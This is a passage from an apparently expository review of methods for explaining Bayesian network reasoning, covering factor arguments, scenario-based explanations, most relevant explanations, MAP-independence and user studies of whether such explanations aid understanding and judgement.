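| ALARM | median, percentage points | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| ALARM | mean, log odds | 2.01 | 2.06 |

Sevilla judged the approximation far from perfect but qualitatively right, and clearly better than ignoring the evidence. That is fair for the average error in percentage points, but the approximation does much less well when error is measured in log odds. In ALARM, the arguments are hardly better than the prior on this measure, and a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by five or more. Errors of that size barely show in percentage points when a probability is close to 0 or 1, but they would matter a great deal to someone asking whether a rare emergency had become ten times as likely.

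In 11.5% of the ASIA queries, the prior was exactly right, which means the evidence had made no difference. The arguments were exactly right in only 8%, so in at least 3.5% of the queries they implied some change, perhaps a tiny one, where none had occurred.

The benchmark was also imperfect. Sevilla compared the arguments with the output of message passing, which is exact only in networks without loops, and both ASIA and ALARM have loops. Exact methods can handle networks of this size and would have made a cleaner test.

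In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues repeated the check on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The mean error was 7 to 14 percentage points. The arguments ranked the queries in nearly the same order as message passing did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92 in every network, so a reader could rely on them to judge which of two conclusions was more probable. But they tended to make the evidence seem stronger than it was, which would often leave the reader too confident. The people who tried these explanations still rated them as more helpful for understanding than the alternatives.

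### Explanations that read well

The check is most useful for catching an explanation that is wrong as a whole even though each sentence in it is true. For the lawn, the program would treat the two paths as separate arguments. The path through rain multiplies the odds of wet grass by 2.4, and the path through the sprinkler multiplies them by 0.53. Together they raise the probability from 65% to 70%, close to the correct 75%.

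To save space, the program might print only one of these arguments. "It is cloudy, so the sprinkler is probably off, so the grass is less likely to be wet" is clear and correct at every step, but it would lead the reader to a probability of 49%. The argument about rain alone would lead to 81%. The published tests used all the arguments the program found, whereas users typically see only a handful of the strongest. A developer should therefore run the check on the arguments the user will read.

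An argument can reach the right total by the wrong route. Suppose the second ASIA argument went through shortness of breath instead of smoking. Bronchitis causes shortness of breath, which is a sign of lung cancer, so the argument would sound just as plausible, and with the same factor of 1.3 it would still bring the total to 60%. But nobody has observed whether this patient is short of breath, so no evidence can pass that way. INSITE's method would expose the error, because deleting the arrow from bronchitis to shortness of breath leaves the probability of cancer at 60%, while deleting the arrow from smoking to bronchitis lowers it to 53%.

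## Can a story explain a probability?

Explanations based on paths and arguments trace the evidence through a network one step at a time. People often instead imagine complete accounts of what might have happened and ask which is the most believable. This was the more common strategy when Henrion and Druzdzel recorded people thinking aloud about Harry's sneezing. In a typical account, Harry is sneezing because he has a cold, there is no cat, and a dog made the paw-prints. Such an account is a *scenario*, an assignment of values to several variables, told as one coherent story.

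### How jurors use stories

The best-known evidence that people reason this way comes from research on juries. Jurors hear a lot of evidence in a scrambled order. Hastie and Pennington (2026), in a law review article from the 1990s, propose that jurors summarize what happened and base their verdict on the summary instead of on the "raw" evidence. The summary is usually a narrative, so psychologists call this the story model. According to the Open University's *Jury decision making*, it is the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

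In experiments, making a story easier or harder to construct changed people's verdicts, although they remembered the evidence equally well. This supports explaining a network through stories, because people already think in them. But arranging facts into a story can therefore also change what readers believe without giving them new evidence.

### Stories for and against

QIQ, Henrion and Druzdzel's program, prints stories for and against a conclusion, with their probabilities. It leaves out variables that cannot affect the answer, puts causes before effects and marks surprises with "but", as in "cat, but no allergy". For each side, it lists the most probable stories and groups the rest once they make up less than 15% of that side's total probability.

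Suppose a patient has a positive X-ray and is breathless, but the doctor doesn't know whether the patient smokes or lives in heavy pollution. Eight stories are possible:

| Smoking | Pollution | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | High | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Smoker | Low | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Non-smoker | High | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Non-smoker | Low | 0.6% | 57.1% |
| Total | | 10.3% | 89.7% |

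Each figure is the product of the relevant entries in the network's tables, divided by the sum of all eight products. For the smoker with cancer in low pollution, the product is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.0047. The eight products add up to 0.0661, so this story has a probability of 7.2%.

QIQ then compares the leading stories by their differences, on the principle that people find this easier than judging each story by itself. Here the best story without cancer is eight times as probable as the best story with it. Non-smokers are more common than smokers (0.70 to 0.30), and being free of cancer is far more common among non-smokers than having cancer is among smokers (0.999 to 0.03). But the two findings are much more likely with cancer than without it (0.585 to 0.06).

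If a reader looked only at these two stories, the probability of cancer would seem to be 11%, close to the correct 10.3%. But the more probable story is less satisfying, because in it a healthy non-smoker has a false alarm on the X-ray and happens to be breathless for some other reason. The cancer story accounts for both findings, so a reader would probably prefer it if they judged the stories as a juror might.

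### Choosing the single best story

For this patient the *most probable explanation*, which covers all the unobserved variables, is the healthy non-smoker in low pollution. In the partial version, the user chooses only some of the variables, H, and the program finds the values h that maximise

Σ P(h, i | e)

where e is the evidence and the sum runs over all values i of the other unobserved variables. Researchers call the result the *maximum a posteriori* assignment, or MAP. The program adds up the stories first and chooses afterwards, and this can reverse the answer.

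In Henrion and Druzdzel's own example, the most probable story leaves out a cold that Harry more likely than not has. When all Harry knows is that he is sneezing, the most probable story without a cold, in which a cat causes an allergy, has a probability of 0.48, and the most probable story with one has 0.47. Other, less probable stories that include a cold bring the total probability of a cold to 0.52.

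The gap can be much larger. Suppose a conclusion is true in six stories with a probability of 0.1 each and false in two stories with a probability of 0.2 each. The conclusion is probably true, with a total probability of 0.6, even though each story against it is twice as probable as any story for it.

The number of stories supporting each conclusion may depend only on how someone built the network. In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014) give the example of Mr Smith, who usually goes hiking on holiday if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he is not. Smith survives the holiday. If the network treats hiking as one option, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 equivalent trails separately, the most probable explanation is that he was ill and stayed at home. The hiking story has a probability of 76%,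 which the second network divides among 100 stories of less than 1% each. The story of staying at home ill has a probability of 15% in both networks, and the probability that Smith was healthy is 84% in both.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that these errors come from showing a single story. QIQ also prints the total for each side, and the totals are exact when they include every story. Henrion and Druzdzel's impression from early work was that two to four scenarios would account for most of the probability in many real cases. But in Mr Smith's case, QIQ would have to print more than 80 nearly identical stories about trails to stay within its 15% limit.

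Probability may also be the wrong basis for choosing which stories to print. Henrion and Druzdzel suggested considering the consequences too, since a doctor may need to read an unlikely story that ends in death before a likelier one that ends harmlessly.

### The pull of detail

People can also find a story more believable because it is more detailed. In a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that a woman named Linda, whose description suggested an interest in social justice, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

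Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. For the patient above, "cancer" has a probability of 10.3%, "a smoker with cancer" 8.5% and "a smoker with cancer in low pollution" 7.2%. The longer versions may still be more convincing, because they give the cancer a cause. In one survey, readers had the least doubt when they were given scenarios, but that is good only if the added confidence is justified.

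Henrion and Druzdzel knew that reasoning by stories leads to biased judgements. They still explained with stories, because people prefer them, but chose the stories by probability and printed the numbers. A reader who compares 7.2% with 10.3% can easily spot the fallacy, though the numbers help less if the reader later remembers only the story.

Another objection, raised by Lacave and Díez, is that the algorithm that computes the probabilities does not use stories, so the explanation is a reconstruction. But the posterior equals the sum of the stories' probabilities whichever algorithm computes it, so a list of stories with totals is faithful to the result, and anyone can check it by adding up. The list doesn't describe the steps of the computation. It also doesn't show which finding mattered most, since the positive X-ray and the breathlessness are part of all eight stories.

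### Scenarios in court

QIQ accepts any assignment of values as a scenario, even "Jane had no knife, Jane did not stab Mark, Mark died". Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2016), in *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios*, wanted stories that a judge or juror would recognise as accounts of a crime, so they built the stories into the network from the start. Each story has its own node, with arrows to its events, and if the story is true, all its events must be true. Labels on the arrows between events show whether one caused the next or only came before it. A program can then produce text such as "Then Jane stabbed Mark. Therefore, Mark died."

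Vlek and colleagues measure a story's quality by three standards from Pennington and Hastie's work:

- A story is *complete* if it matches a scheme for that kind of event, with nothing missing or left over. Their murder scheme consists of a motive, an opportunity, the killing and the death.
- It is *consistent* if its events can all be true together. Jane cannot be at the cinema and at Mark's home at the same time, so a story with both gets a probability of zero.
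- Its *plausibility* depends on how probable its events are before any evidence, and how probable each is given the events that lead to it. The report lists any with a probability of 1% or less.

An *evidential gap* is an implausible event with no evidence to support it. In the rival story about Mark's death, Jane drops the knife and Mark falls on it. This story has two gaps, that Mark fell on the knife and that the fall killed him. Given the evidence, the story has a probability of 1%, and the stabbing has 97%.

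The method also reports how strongly the evidence supports each story, measured as the story's posterior probability divided by its prior. A ratio of 10 to 100 counts as "moderate" support, 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

Vlek and colleagues tried the method on a Dutch case in which a man they call Adam was suspected of helping Bert to move the body of Chris, whom Bert had killed. Adam's DNA was on the body. They gave each of three stories a prior of 0.1%:

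| Story | Probability of the DNA match | Posterior of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Adam helped to carry the body | 99% | 53% |
| Bert acted alone, and the DNA came from a couch | 10% | 12% |
| Bert acted alone, and the DNA came from a blanket Adam had used | 90% | 29% |

The first court considered only the carrying and the couch, and convicted Adam. The appeal court also considered the blanket and found the evidence insufficient. This mattered because, in the network, ruling out the blanket would raise the probability that Adam helped from 53% to 75%. In the table, Adam's story is much more probable than either alternative, but the two innocent stories have a combined probability of 41%.

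The verbal scale hides most of this. All three stories have "strong" support, because the evidence made them 530, 118 and 291 times as probable. The DNA match is "moderate" evidence for each of them, although the match is ten times as likely if Adam carried the body as it is if the DNA came from the couch. Since every story started with a probability of one in 1,000, no evidence could give any of them "very strong" support.

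Building stories into the network can also change the probabilities. Suppose two events each have a prior of 1% and no direct link, but belong to the same story, which has a prior of 0.1%. Learning that one event happened raises the probability of the other from 1% to 11%. Vlek and colleagues regard this as a proper effect of a story's coherence. That is reasonable if the events really belong together, but the size of the effect depends on the story's prior, which they set at 0.1% for lack of better information.

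The method works only on networks built in this way, and estimating all the probabilities is difficult. Vlek and colleagues reply that using one method to both build and explain a network also has advantages, because the stories are easy to extract from the finished network. They had not yet tested whether judges or jurors find the reports helpful.

### The most relevant explanation

A complete story often includes details that have nothing to do with the evidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore let an explanation x include any number of the target variables, and choose the explanation with the highest *generalised Bayes factor*, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of x. (Its logarithm is the weight of evidence.) If the evidence has made an explanation more probable, adding an irrelevant detail lowers its score. For the breathless patient with the positive X-ray, "lung cancer"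 scores 9.75 and "lung cancer in a smoker" 9.58, so the *most relevant explanation* is "lung cancer".

For the same patient, the most probable explanation includes "no cancer". The two methods give different results because they measure different things. The evidence raised the odds of cancer more than those of any other explanation, but the probability of cancer is still only 10.3%. Derks and de Waal give a case in which smoking is a probable cause of breathlessness but not the most relevant one.

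Yuan and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four gates, in which current is flowing because something is defective. Either gate A has failed, or gate B has failed together with C or D. The most relevant explanation is that B and C are defective, with a score of 42.6, just ahead of A at 39.4. But C is more likely to be working than not, and the probability that both B and C are defective is only 39%, so an engineer who replaced both would usually throw away at least one working gate.

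Yuan and colleagues argue in defence that a high probability does not make something a good explanation. The most probable statement about any single gate is that D works, at 70%, and this does nothing to explain the current. They also recommend showing several explanations, after removing those that only add detail to a better one. For the circuit, this leaves the three basic faults. In Mr Smith's case, their method gives "healthy" as the best explanation of his survival, however many trails the network lists.

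### Would another fact change the story?

A reader may also want to know whether the best explanation depends on something nobody has checked. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) defines an explanation as *MAP-independent* of a set of unobserved variables if it would remain the best one whatever values those variables had.

Even an observation that confirms what was expected can change the best explanation. In one of Kwisthout's examples, a component has a 0.6 probability of working normally. The hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 if the component is working normally and 0.3 if it is not, which gives 0.48 overall, so the best explanation is that the hypothesis is false. If someone checks the component and finds it working normally, as expected, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.6 and the best explanation is that the hypothesis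 is true.

Testing one variable at a time can miss such changes. In another example, the probability of the hypothesis never exceeds 0.44 when only one of two facts is known, but a certain combination of the two raises it to 0.6. A thorough check has to try every combination, about a million for 20 yes-or-no variables. Kwisthout proved that the general problem is extremely hard to compute. Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues have since worked on faster searches in *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (2023).

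The result describes how secure an explanation is, not how the network arrived at it. *Surfing the waves of explanation* (Renooij) points out that the result concerns possible future observations rather than the present evidence. *Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations* (Renooij, 2022) suggests using it to tell users how robust the best explanation is. *Extending MAP-independence for Bayesian network explainability* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2022) connects it with stability, which means that similar cases should get similar explanations.

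A decision can depend on facts that would not change a robust explanation. For the breathless patient with the positive X-ray, "no cancer" remains the best explanation whatever the doctor learns about smoking and pollution, since even a smoker in heavy pollution would have only a 34% probability of cancer. But learning that the patient smokes would raise the probability above 20%, the threshold at which the doctor in the earlier example orders a biopsy.

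## Do explanations help people understand the network?

Babakov and colleagues point out that most researchers who designed explanations of Bayesian networks never showed them to their intended readers. Several teams have done so in the last few years. Nearly all of them asked readers how well they felt they understood, but only one clearly scored readers' answers to questions about a network.

### What people get wrong without help

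According to research summarised in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, people with no training in probability usually revise their beliefs in the right direction when they learn a new fact, but are less accurate about how far to revise them. When Harry was sneezing, for example, most people saw that the paw-prints made a cold less likely, which required them to judge only the direction of the change.

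*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists three errors that psychologists know people make: they treat irrelevant facts as relevant, explain away too little, and draw inferences that are too conservative. Psychologists call the first error a *Markov violation*, after the independence rule it breaks. In the cancer network, for example, once a biopsy has established that the patient has cancer, the X-ray has no further bearing on breathlessness, but many people would still think breathlessness more likely if the X-ray is positive.

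Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, measured the size of the error. Each of 112 students at New York University learned an invented theory with four variables, then rated 32 probabilities from 0 to 100. In the economics version, low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and these two affect job mobility. Once students know that interest rates are low, the trade deficit should not change their estimate of savings. But students who had learned that every cause makes its effect more likely rated one of these middle variables 9.6 points higher, on average, when the other was present than when it was absent.

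The other students learned that one of the four links works the opposite way, for example that high savings prevent high job mobility. Nobody had told them whether job mobility was high, so this link was also irrelevant to the question. Yet the gap shrank to 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Rehder's explanation is that people consider only a few combinations of values, starting from one that obviously fits all the causal links, such as everything present or everything absent. This makes combinations in which everything goes together seem more common than they are. If one link is preventive, no combination fits all four links, so people have no obvious place to start and the bias disappears. The evidence is moderate. The account fitted 68% of the students in the first group better than a version without special starting points did.

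The same habit would weaken explaining away. Someone who starts by imagining a smoker with cancer in heavy pollution will tend to think of the two causes as going together. When they learn about the pollution, they would lower the probability of smoking by too little. In an earlier experiment that Rehder describes, students explained away much less than they should have according to a correct model fitted to their answers.

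These students learned the links as sentences without probabilities, so the experiments show that their answers were inconsistent with one another, not that they misread numbers. Real networks add further difficulties. *Individuals vs. BARD*, summarizing a large literature, includes among these difficulties evidence that depends on other evidence, such as the letter that only repeats the radiologist's report, and long lines of argument.

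A network is even harder to understand when several paths connect the same two variables. Nyberg and colleagues cite Pilditch and colleagues (2025) for the claim that even experts cannot tell which path will be stronger, but they give no figures. Nyberg and colleagues' own test materials show why the claim is plausible. They include two versions of the sunscreen network, with the same arrows and background story. In one version, learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the skin condition by 32 percentage points through the link with the beach and lowers it by 4 points directly, for a total increase of 28. In the other, the total is the same, but the direct link has the larger effect. A reader who has only the diagram and the total therefore cannot tell which path is stronger.

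### Which explanations do people say they understand?

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, asked 20 people to play a detective investigating Mark's death, the case for which Vlek and colleagues had built their network about Jane and the knife. Only three of the 20 claimed even basic knowledge of Bayesian networks. The participants received the bare network and four explanations of it:

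- the report on scenarios by Vlek and colleagues
- arguments drawn as a tree, by the method of Timmer and colleagues
- a method by Kyrimi and Marsh with three levels of detail, which lists the important findings, then the variables that carry their effect, then the effect on each of those variables
- the most probable explanation written out as text, by a method that Butz and two colleagues had developed

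Participants described in their own words what they took from each. Two researchers then sorted the answers by whether the person had reached a conclusion and whether they had doubts about it.

People had the fewest doubts with the scenarios, where 12 of the 20 were sure of their conclusion. With the three-level method, 13 people could not reach a conclusion. But when Butz and colleagues asked which version gave the most insight, 11 people chose the bare network, four the scenarios and three the text. Much of the confusion came from the lack of a legend. Nine people wanted to know what the percentages meant, seven asked about the arrows or how the pictures were produced, and five were confused by the label "infinite" for the strength of an argument.

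The result favours scenarios less than it seems to. Butz and colleagues acknowledge that the case came from the researchers who developed the scenario method, which may have biased the comparison. They also measured only whether people felt able to reach a conclusion. They could have checked those conclusions against Vlek and colleagues' network, which gives the stabbing a probability of 97%, but they did not. Someone who was certain that Mark fell on the knife would have counted as having no doubts.

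The team published a fuller version, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022). Nyberg and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing it as a study of how well users performed. Its abstract refers to questions about "perceived understanding". Butz's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), which covers the same research, says the aim was to find out whether users indicate that they understand, "no matter if there is an actual causal understanding or not".

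*Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* concludes in its abstract that short sentences are easier to understand than tables with additional probabilities. That plausibly describes what people like, but it doesn't follow that the numbers should be left out, because a sentence can feel clearer without its number and still leave the reader with the wrong probability.

### Rating factor arguments

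Sevilla and colleagues also collected opinions, this time on their own factor arguments. Their 25 participants were computer scientists and engineers from the researchers' professional network. Most had only a general idea of what a Bayesian network is, and seven had never heard of one. The researchers dropped four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

Each participant saw two cases from the ASIA network about lung disease, with three explanations of each. The baseline, which always came first, gave the target's probability before and after the evidence in one sentence, with screenshots of the network. The factor arguments and the three-level method followed in varying order. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then voted for the one that best helped them understand the network's reasoning.

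| | Baseline | Three-level method | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy to follow" | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| "Helped me to understand how and why" the probability changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The factor arguments were no easier to follow than the single sentence, but people found them clearly more helpful. The statistical test used on the votes treats all 41 as independent, although they came from only 21 people, each voting on two cases. The preference is probably strong enough to pass a stricter test. Some participants thought the arguments were too detailed, while others found the detail useful. When asked which explanations they would combine, participants most often chose the factor arguments together with the plain before-and-after sentence.

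Some of the gap between the two full explanations may come from wording. In one case, the patient has an abnormal X-ray but no breathlessness, and the target is bronchitis. The three-level explanation says that "tuberculosis or cancer" has become 23.9 points less likely to be "false", and that no significant factor supports this, although the abnormal X-ray clearly caused it. It lists the absence of breathlessness among the factors that "do not support the DECREASED likelihood". A reader must work through four negatives to learn that a patient who breathes easily is less likely to have one of these diseases. Several participants complained that they couldn't see why the explanation had disregarded some of the evidence.

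The ratings also cannot show whether an explanation is correct. Factor arguments tend to overstate the evidence, but a participant who became overconfident as a result would have had no reason to give a lower score.

### The general public and a car accident

Babakov and colleagues tried the same method on a broader group. They recruited 124 people online, all with at least a technical or community college education and most with little experience with Bayesian networks. After an introduction based on ASIA, participants took a five-question quiz, in which the last two questions were about the cancer network.

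| Quiz question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What is this study for? | 96% |
| What does a Bayesian network model? | 98% |
| Which of these is an example of a variable? | 65% |
| Which variable directly causes which? | 84% |
| Can an abnormal X-ray affect the other variables? | 85% |

Half the participants answered every quiz question correctly. On the question about variables, 22 people chose "The probability that a patient has lung cancer" rather than the correct answer, "Patient lives in a polluted area", confusing a variable with its probability. On the last question, 15 people, about one in eight, thought that an X-ray could not affect anything because no arrow leaves it. The introduction had explicitly covered the rule being tested, and nobody had to apply it to a new case or work out the size of an effect, so the quiz shows only that most people can remember the rule for a few minutes.

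The researchers then removed three people whose answers were careless or written by AI, eight who finished in under 15 minutes, and 25 (a fifth of the quiz-takers) who got fewer than four quiz questions right. So the remaining 88 had already shown that they understood the basics.

Each participant saw one case from a car insurance network. In the first case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first saw this change without an explanation and rated whether the prediction was clear, was well justified and needed an explanation. They then saw two factor arguments, in words and as highlighted paths on the diagram, and rated whether the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

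Most people agreed with all six statements. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations "significantly" improved understanding and trust, but they report no statistical test, and their design could not have supported one. Everyone saw the unexplained version first, so any improvement might come from a second look at the same case. The statements also changed between the two stages, so there is no common score to compare. A person who has just agreed that an explanation is needed is also likely to welcome the one that follows.

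In the first set of ratings, most participants called the prediction justified before they had seen any reasoning, presumably because severe damage fits a serious accident. If people will call a prediction justified without seeing an explanation, their agreement that an explanation is clear or trustworthy is weak evidence that they understood it.

Their written comments are more useful. Before the explanation, they wanted to know how much each fact had contributed and how the model had weighed conflicting facts. Afterwards, many praised the division into separate steps, but some asked why certain facts belonged to one path and not another. Some also noticed that the text did not match the screen. One argument ended by stating that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage, while the screen showed that likelihood more than quadrupling. Both were correct, because the sentence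 covered a single path and the screen showed the effect of all the evidence together, but readers weren't told this. Other participants wanted to change the evidence and see what happened, or asked where the starting probabilities had come from.

### Marking the answers

Nyberg and colleagues gave people questions with right and wrong answers. They recruited participants online in Britain and trained them on a small network about a car battery. People had to answer at least half the tutorial's questions correctly to continue, and 55 failed, dropped out or ran out of time. The 124 who completed the study had been randomly assigned to one of four groups, which got text explanations, coloured and animated pictures, both, or neither. Participants earned 25 pence for each correct answer.

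There were 40 questions about two invented networks, one about rats and one about the skin condition. Each network came in two versions with different correct answers, so that common sense alone would not be enough. Some questions could be answered from the background story, and served as controls. The others were of four kinds:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 11 | Which finding would most increase the probability of the skin condition? |
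| Interaction | 7 | How much would peeling skin have raised it if we did not know about the mutation that also causes peeling? |
| Path | 6 | How much does using the sunscreen raise it by way of the beach? |
| Further inference | 3 | If we now learn that the person ate a certain ice cream, will it rise, fall or stay the same? |

The explanations contained the answers to the first three kinds of question, but the ice cream question required an inference. The explanation showed that having been to the beach greatly raises the probability of the skin condition, and the background story linked the ice cream with the beach. The reader had to combine these facts to conclude that eating the ice cream makes a visit to the beach, and therefore the condition, more probable.

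All three kinds of explanation helped with the first three kinds of question. The gains over the group with no explanation ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 of a mark per question. The researchers also give the gains as odds ratios, the factor by which an explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer:

| Kind of question | Text | Animated pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
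| Interaction | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Further inference | no detectable gain | no detectable gain | no detectable gain |

An odds ratio of 13.5 is large enough to take someone from 40% correct to 90%. By this measure, the explanations helped least with interactions, where people also do badly without help.

Combining text and pictures had a modest advantage. People given both did better on findings than people given only pictures. The researchers also report that people given both did better on paths than people given only text, but that result is borderline (p = 0.075 in their appendix). These results may understate the value of pictures, because the questions were in words that people could often match to phrases in the text, and because the group given only pictures happened to score lowest on a test of spatial reasoning.

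### What the gains measure

The group with no explanation saw the probabilities before and after the evidence, but it could not look at the probability tables or add and remove findings, as users of ordinary software can. Even an expert could not have worked out every answer from that screen. The gains therefore show that people can find an answer in an explanation and use it correctly, but not that they understood the network any better. The result is still useful, because some explanations, such as Rago and colleagues' lists of Shapley values, don't help people even that much.

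The best evidence on that point comes from only three questions, the ones that needed a further inference. With about 31 people in each group, each group's average rests on some 93 answers, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a tenth of a mark. However, the gain was significantly smaller than on the path questions, so the explanations clearly helped less when people had to make an inference themselves. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the short training, and longer training might well give better results.

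The tutorial scores also suggest that people were mainly reading answers off the explanations. Participants' scores on a tutorial about using the explanations best predicted their marks. Their scores on the tutorial about Bayesian networks were only weakly related to performance on the two test networks. This is partly because the tutorial on explanations used questions much like those in the test, but we would still expect people who understood networks better to do noticeably better on questions about them.

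The study also gives some idea of how far to trust the ratings that other teams collected. At the end, participants rated how usable the system was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with their marks, although nobody had told them how well they had done. Ratings are therefore some guide to performance, but they account for only about a sixth of the variation in marks, so people could easily give a higher rating to a method that leads to lower marks.

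These results are hard to check against others because the teams do not agree on how many studies exist. Sevilla and colleagues knew of one study devoted to the question, published by Butz's team in 2022, and of a paper whose authors had shown their own method to clinicians. Babakov and colleagues count two earlier studies, the one with clinicians and the one by Sevilla and colleagues, and omit Butz's. Nyberg and colleagues also count two, Butz's 2022 study and the one by Sevilla and colleagues. None of the three teams counts *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2024) or the trial of INSITE from the early 1990s.

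### Does the reader need to reason alone?

A doctor who reads "without the X-ray, the probability of cancer would be 6.7% instead of 24.4%" can say afterwards how much the X-ray mattered. A test of understanding would take the explanation away and ask about something it did not cover, such as whether smoking would still matter if the X-ray had been negative. It would, because smoking raises the probability of cancer from 0.3% to 0.9% for a breathless patient with a negative X-ray. Apart from the three questions about a further inference, these studies asked no such questions after an explanation.

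The doctor may not need this skill if the network is small enough to explore, because they can enter a negative X-ray, read the new probability, and have the program explain that case too. None of these studies compared explanations with letting users change the evidence and see how the probabilities respond. Babakov and colleagues' participants asked to be able to do this, and Nyberg and colleagues had removed the option. But users still have to think of the right case to try, and someone who believes that an X-ray cannot affect anything has no reason to try one.

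There is some evidence that explanations can improve people's own reasoning. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes experiments by Krynski and Tenenbaum on the problem of interpreting a positive test for a rare disease. When the experimenters told participants why healthy women sometimes have positive mammograms, for example because of benign cysts, correct answers rose from 16% to 42%. In later experiments by Hayes and colleagues, however, causal information sometimes made people's errors smaller but did not guarantee a correct answer.

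In Krynski and Tenenbaum's experiments, giving people a reason for one of the numbers helped. The explanations in this section's studies describe how a network combines its numbers, but not why, for example, 20% of people without cancer have a positive X-ray. The network's tables do not contain such reasons, just as MYCIN's rules did not contain the medical mechanisms behind them, so someone would have to add them when building the network.

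## Do explanations help people tell right conclusions from wrong ones?

Someone who uses a network at work has to decide whether to act on its output, which may be wrong. A doctor, for example, can understand how a network reached a diagnosis and still not know whether to accept it.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer program that gives medical advice should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2, and explanation came first. These are some of the ratings:

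| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

So the physicians would tolerate a program that was sometimes wrong, as long as it could explain its conclusions and they were free to disagree with it. That is sensible if explanations help physicians notice the errors. But the survey recorded what they expected to need, and nearly half of them had no experience with computers. The sample was also unusual, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 physicians linked to Stanford, of whom 41% replied.

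In a later survey described in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations increase their trust, and about 10% disagreed. But a resident physician quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." Other health professionals in the same review feared that less experienced colleagues would follow recommendations automatically.

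### Trust is not the same as good judgement

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate three things that researchers often confuse. *Trust* is an attitude, usually measured with ratings. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the system's advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

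*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) had 63 surgeons and physicians make decisions before and after seeing a computer's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the advice alone. This is evidence that they relied on the advice more, which is an improvement only when the advice is right.

Counting correct decisions doesn't settle the matter either. When there are two options, the share of correct decisions is

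P(advice right) × P(follow | right) + P(advice wrong) × P(reject | wrong)

Suppose a program is right in 75% of cases, and doctors follow 70% of its advice whether or not it is right. They will make the correct decision in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of cases. Now suppose that explanations make them follow 80% of the advice, again whether or not it is right. Their accuracy rises to 65%, but they catch only 20% of the program's errors instead of 30%. To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement, a study has to include wrong advice and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

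### The INSITE trial

INSITE explains a result by leaving out findings and cutting links. Suermondt and Cooper tested it on six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students, who each assessed ten written cases. Each case described a patient around the time of surgery and gave nine monitor readings. The ALARM network computed the probabilities of several emergencies.

For each case, participants first wrote down the possible diagnoses, their reasons and what they would do next. They then used the computer and answered the same questions again. In half the cases they had only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also ask INSITE for explanations. This produced 65 assessments of each kind. An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct and whether the participants' planned actions showed more confidence than before.

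| Outcome | ALARM alone | With explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 | (same test) |
| Rated the network as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| Rated the advice as more than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |
| Rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

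The main benefit was that people with explanations rarely added a wrong diagnosis after using the computer. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. The p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives 0.06. The tests also treat all 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people. The difference was not significant on a second measure of confidence, based on which of four types of action participants chose.

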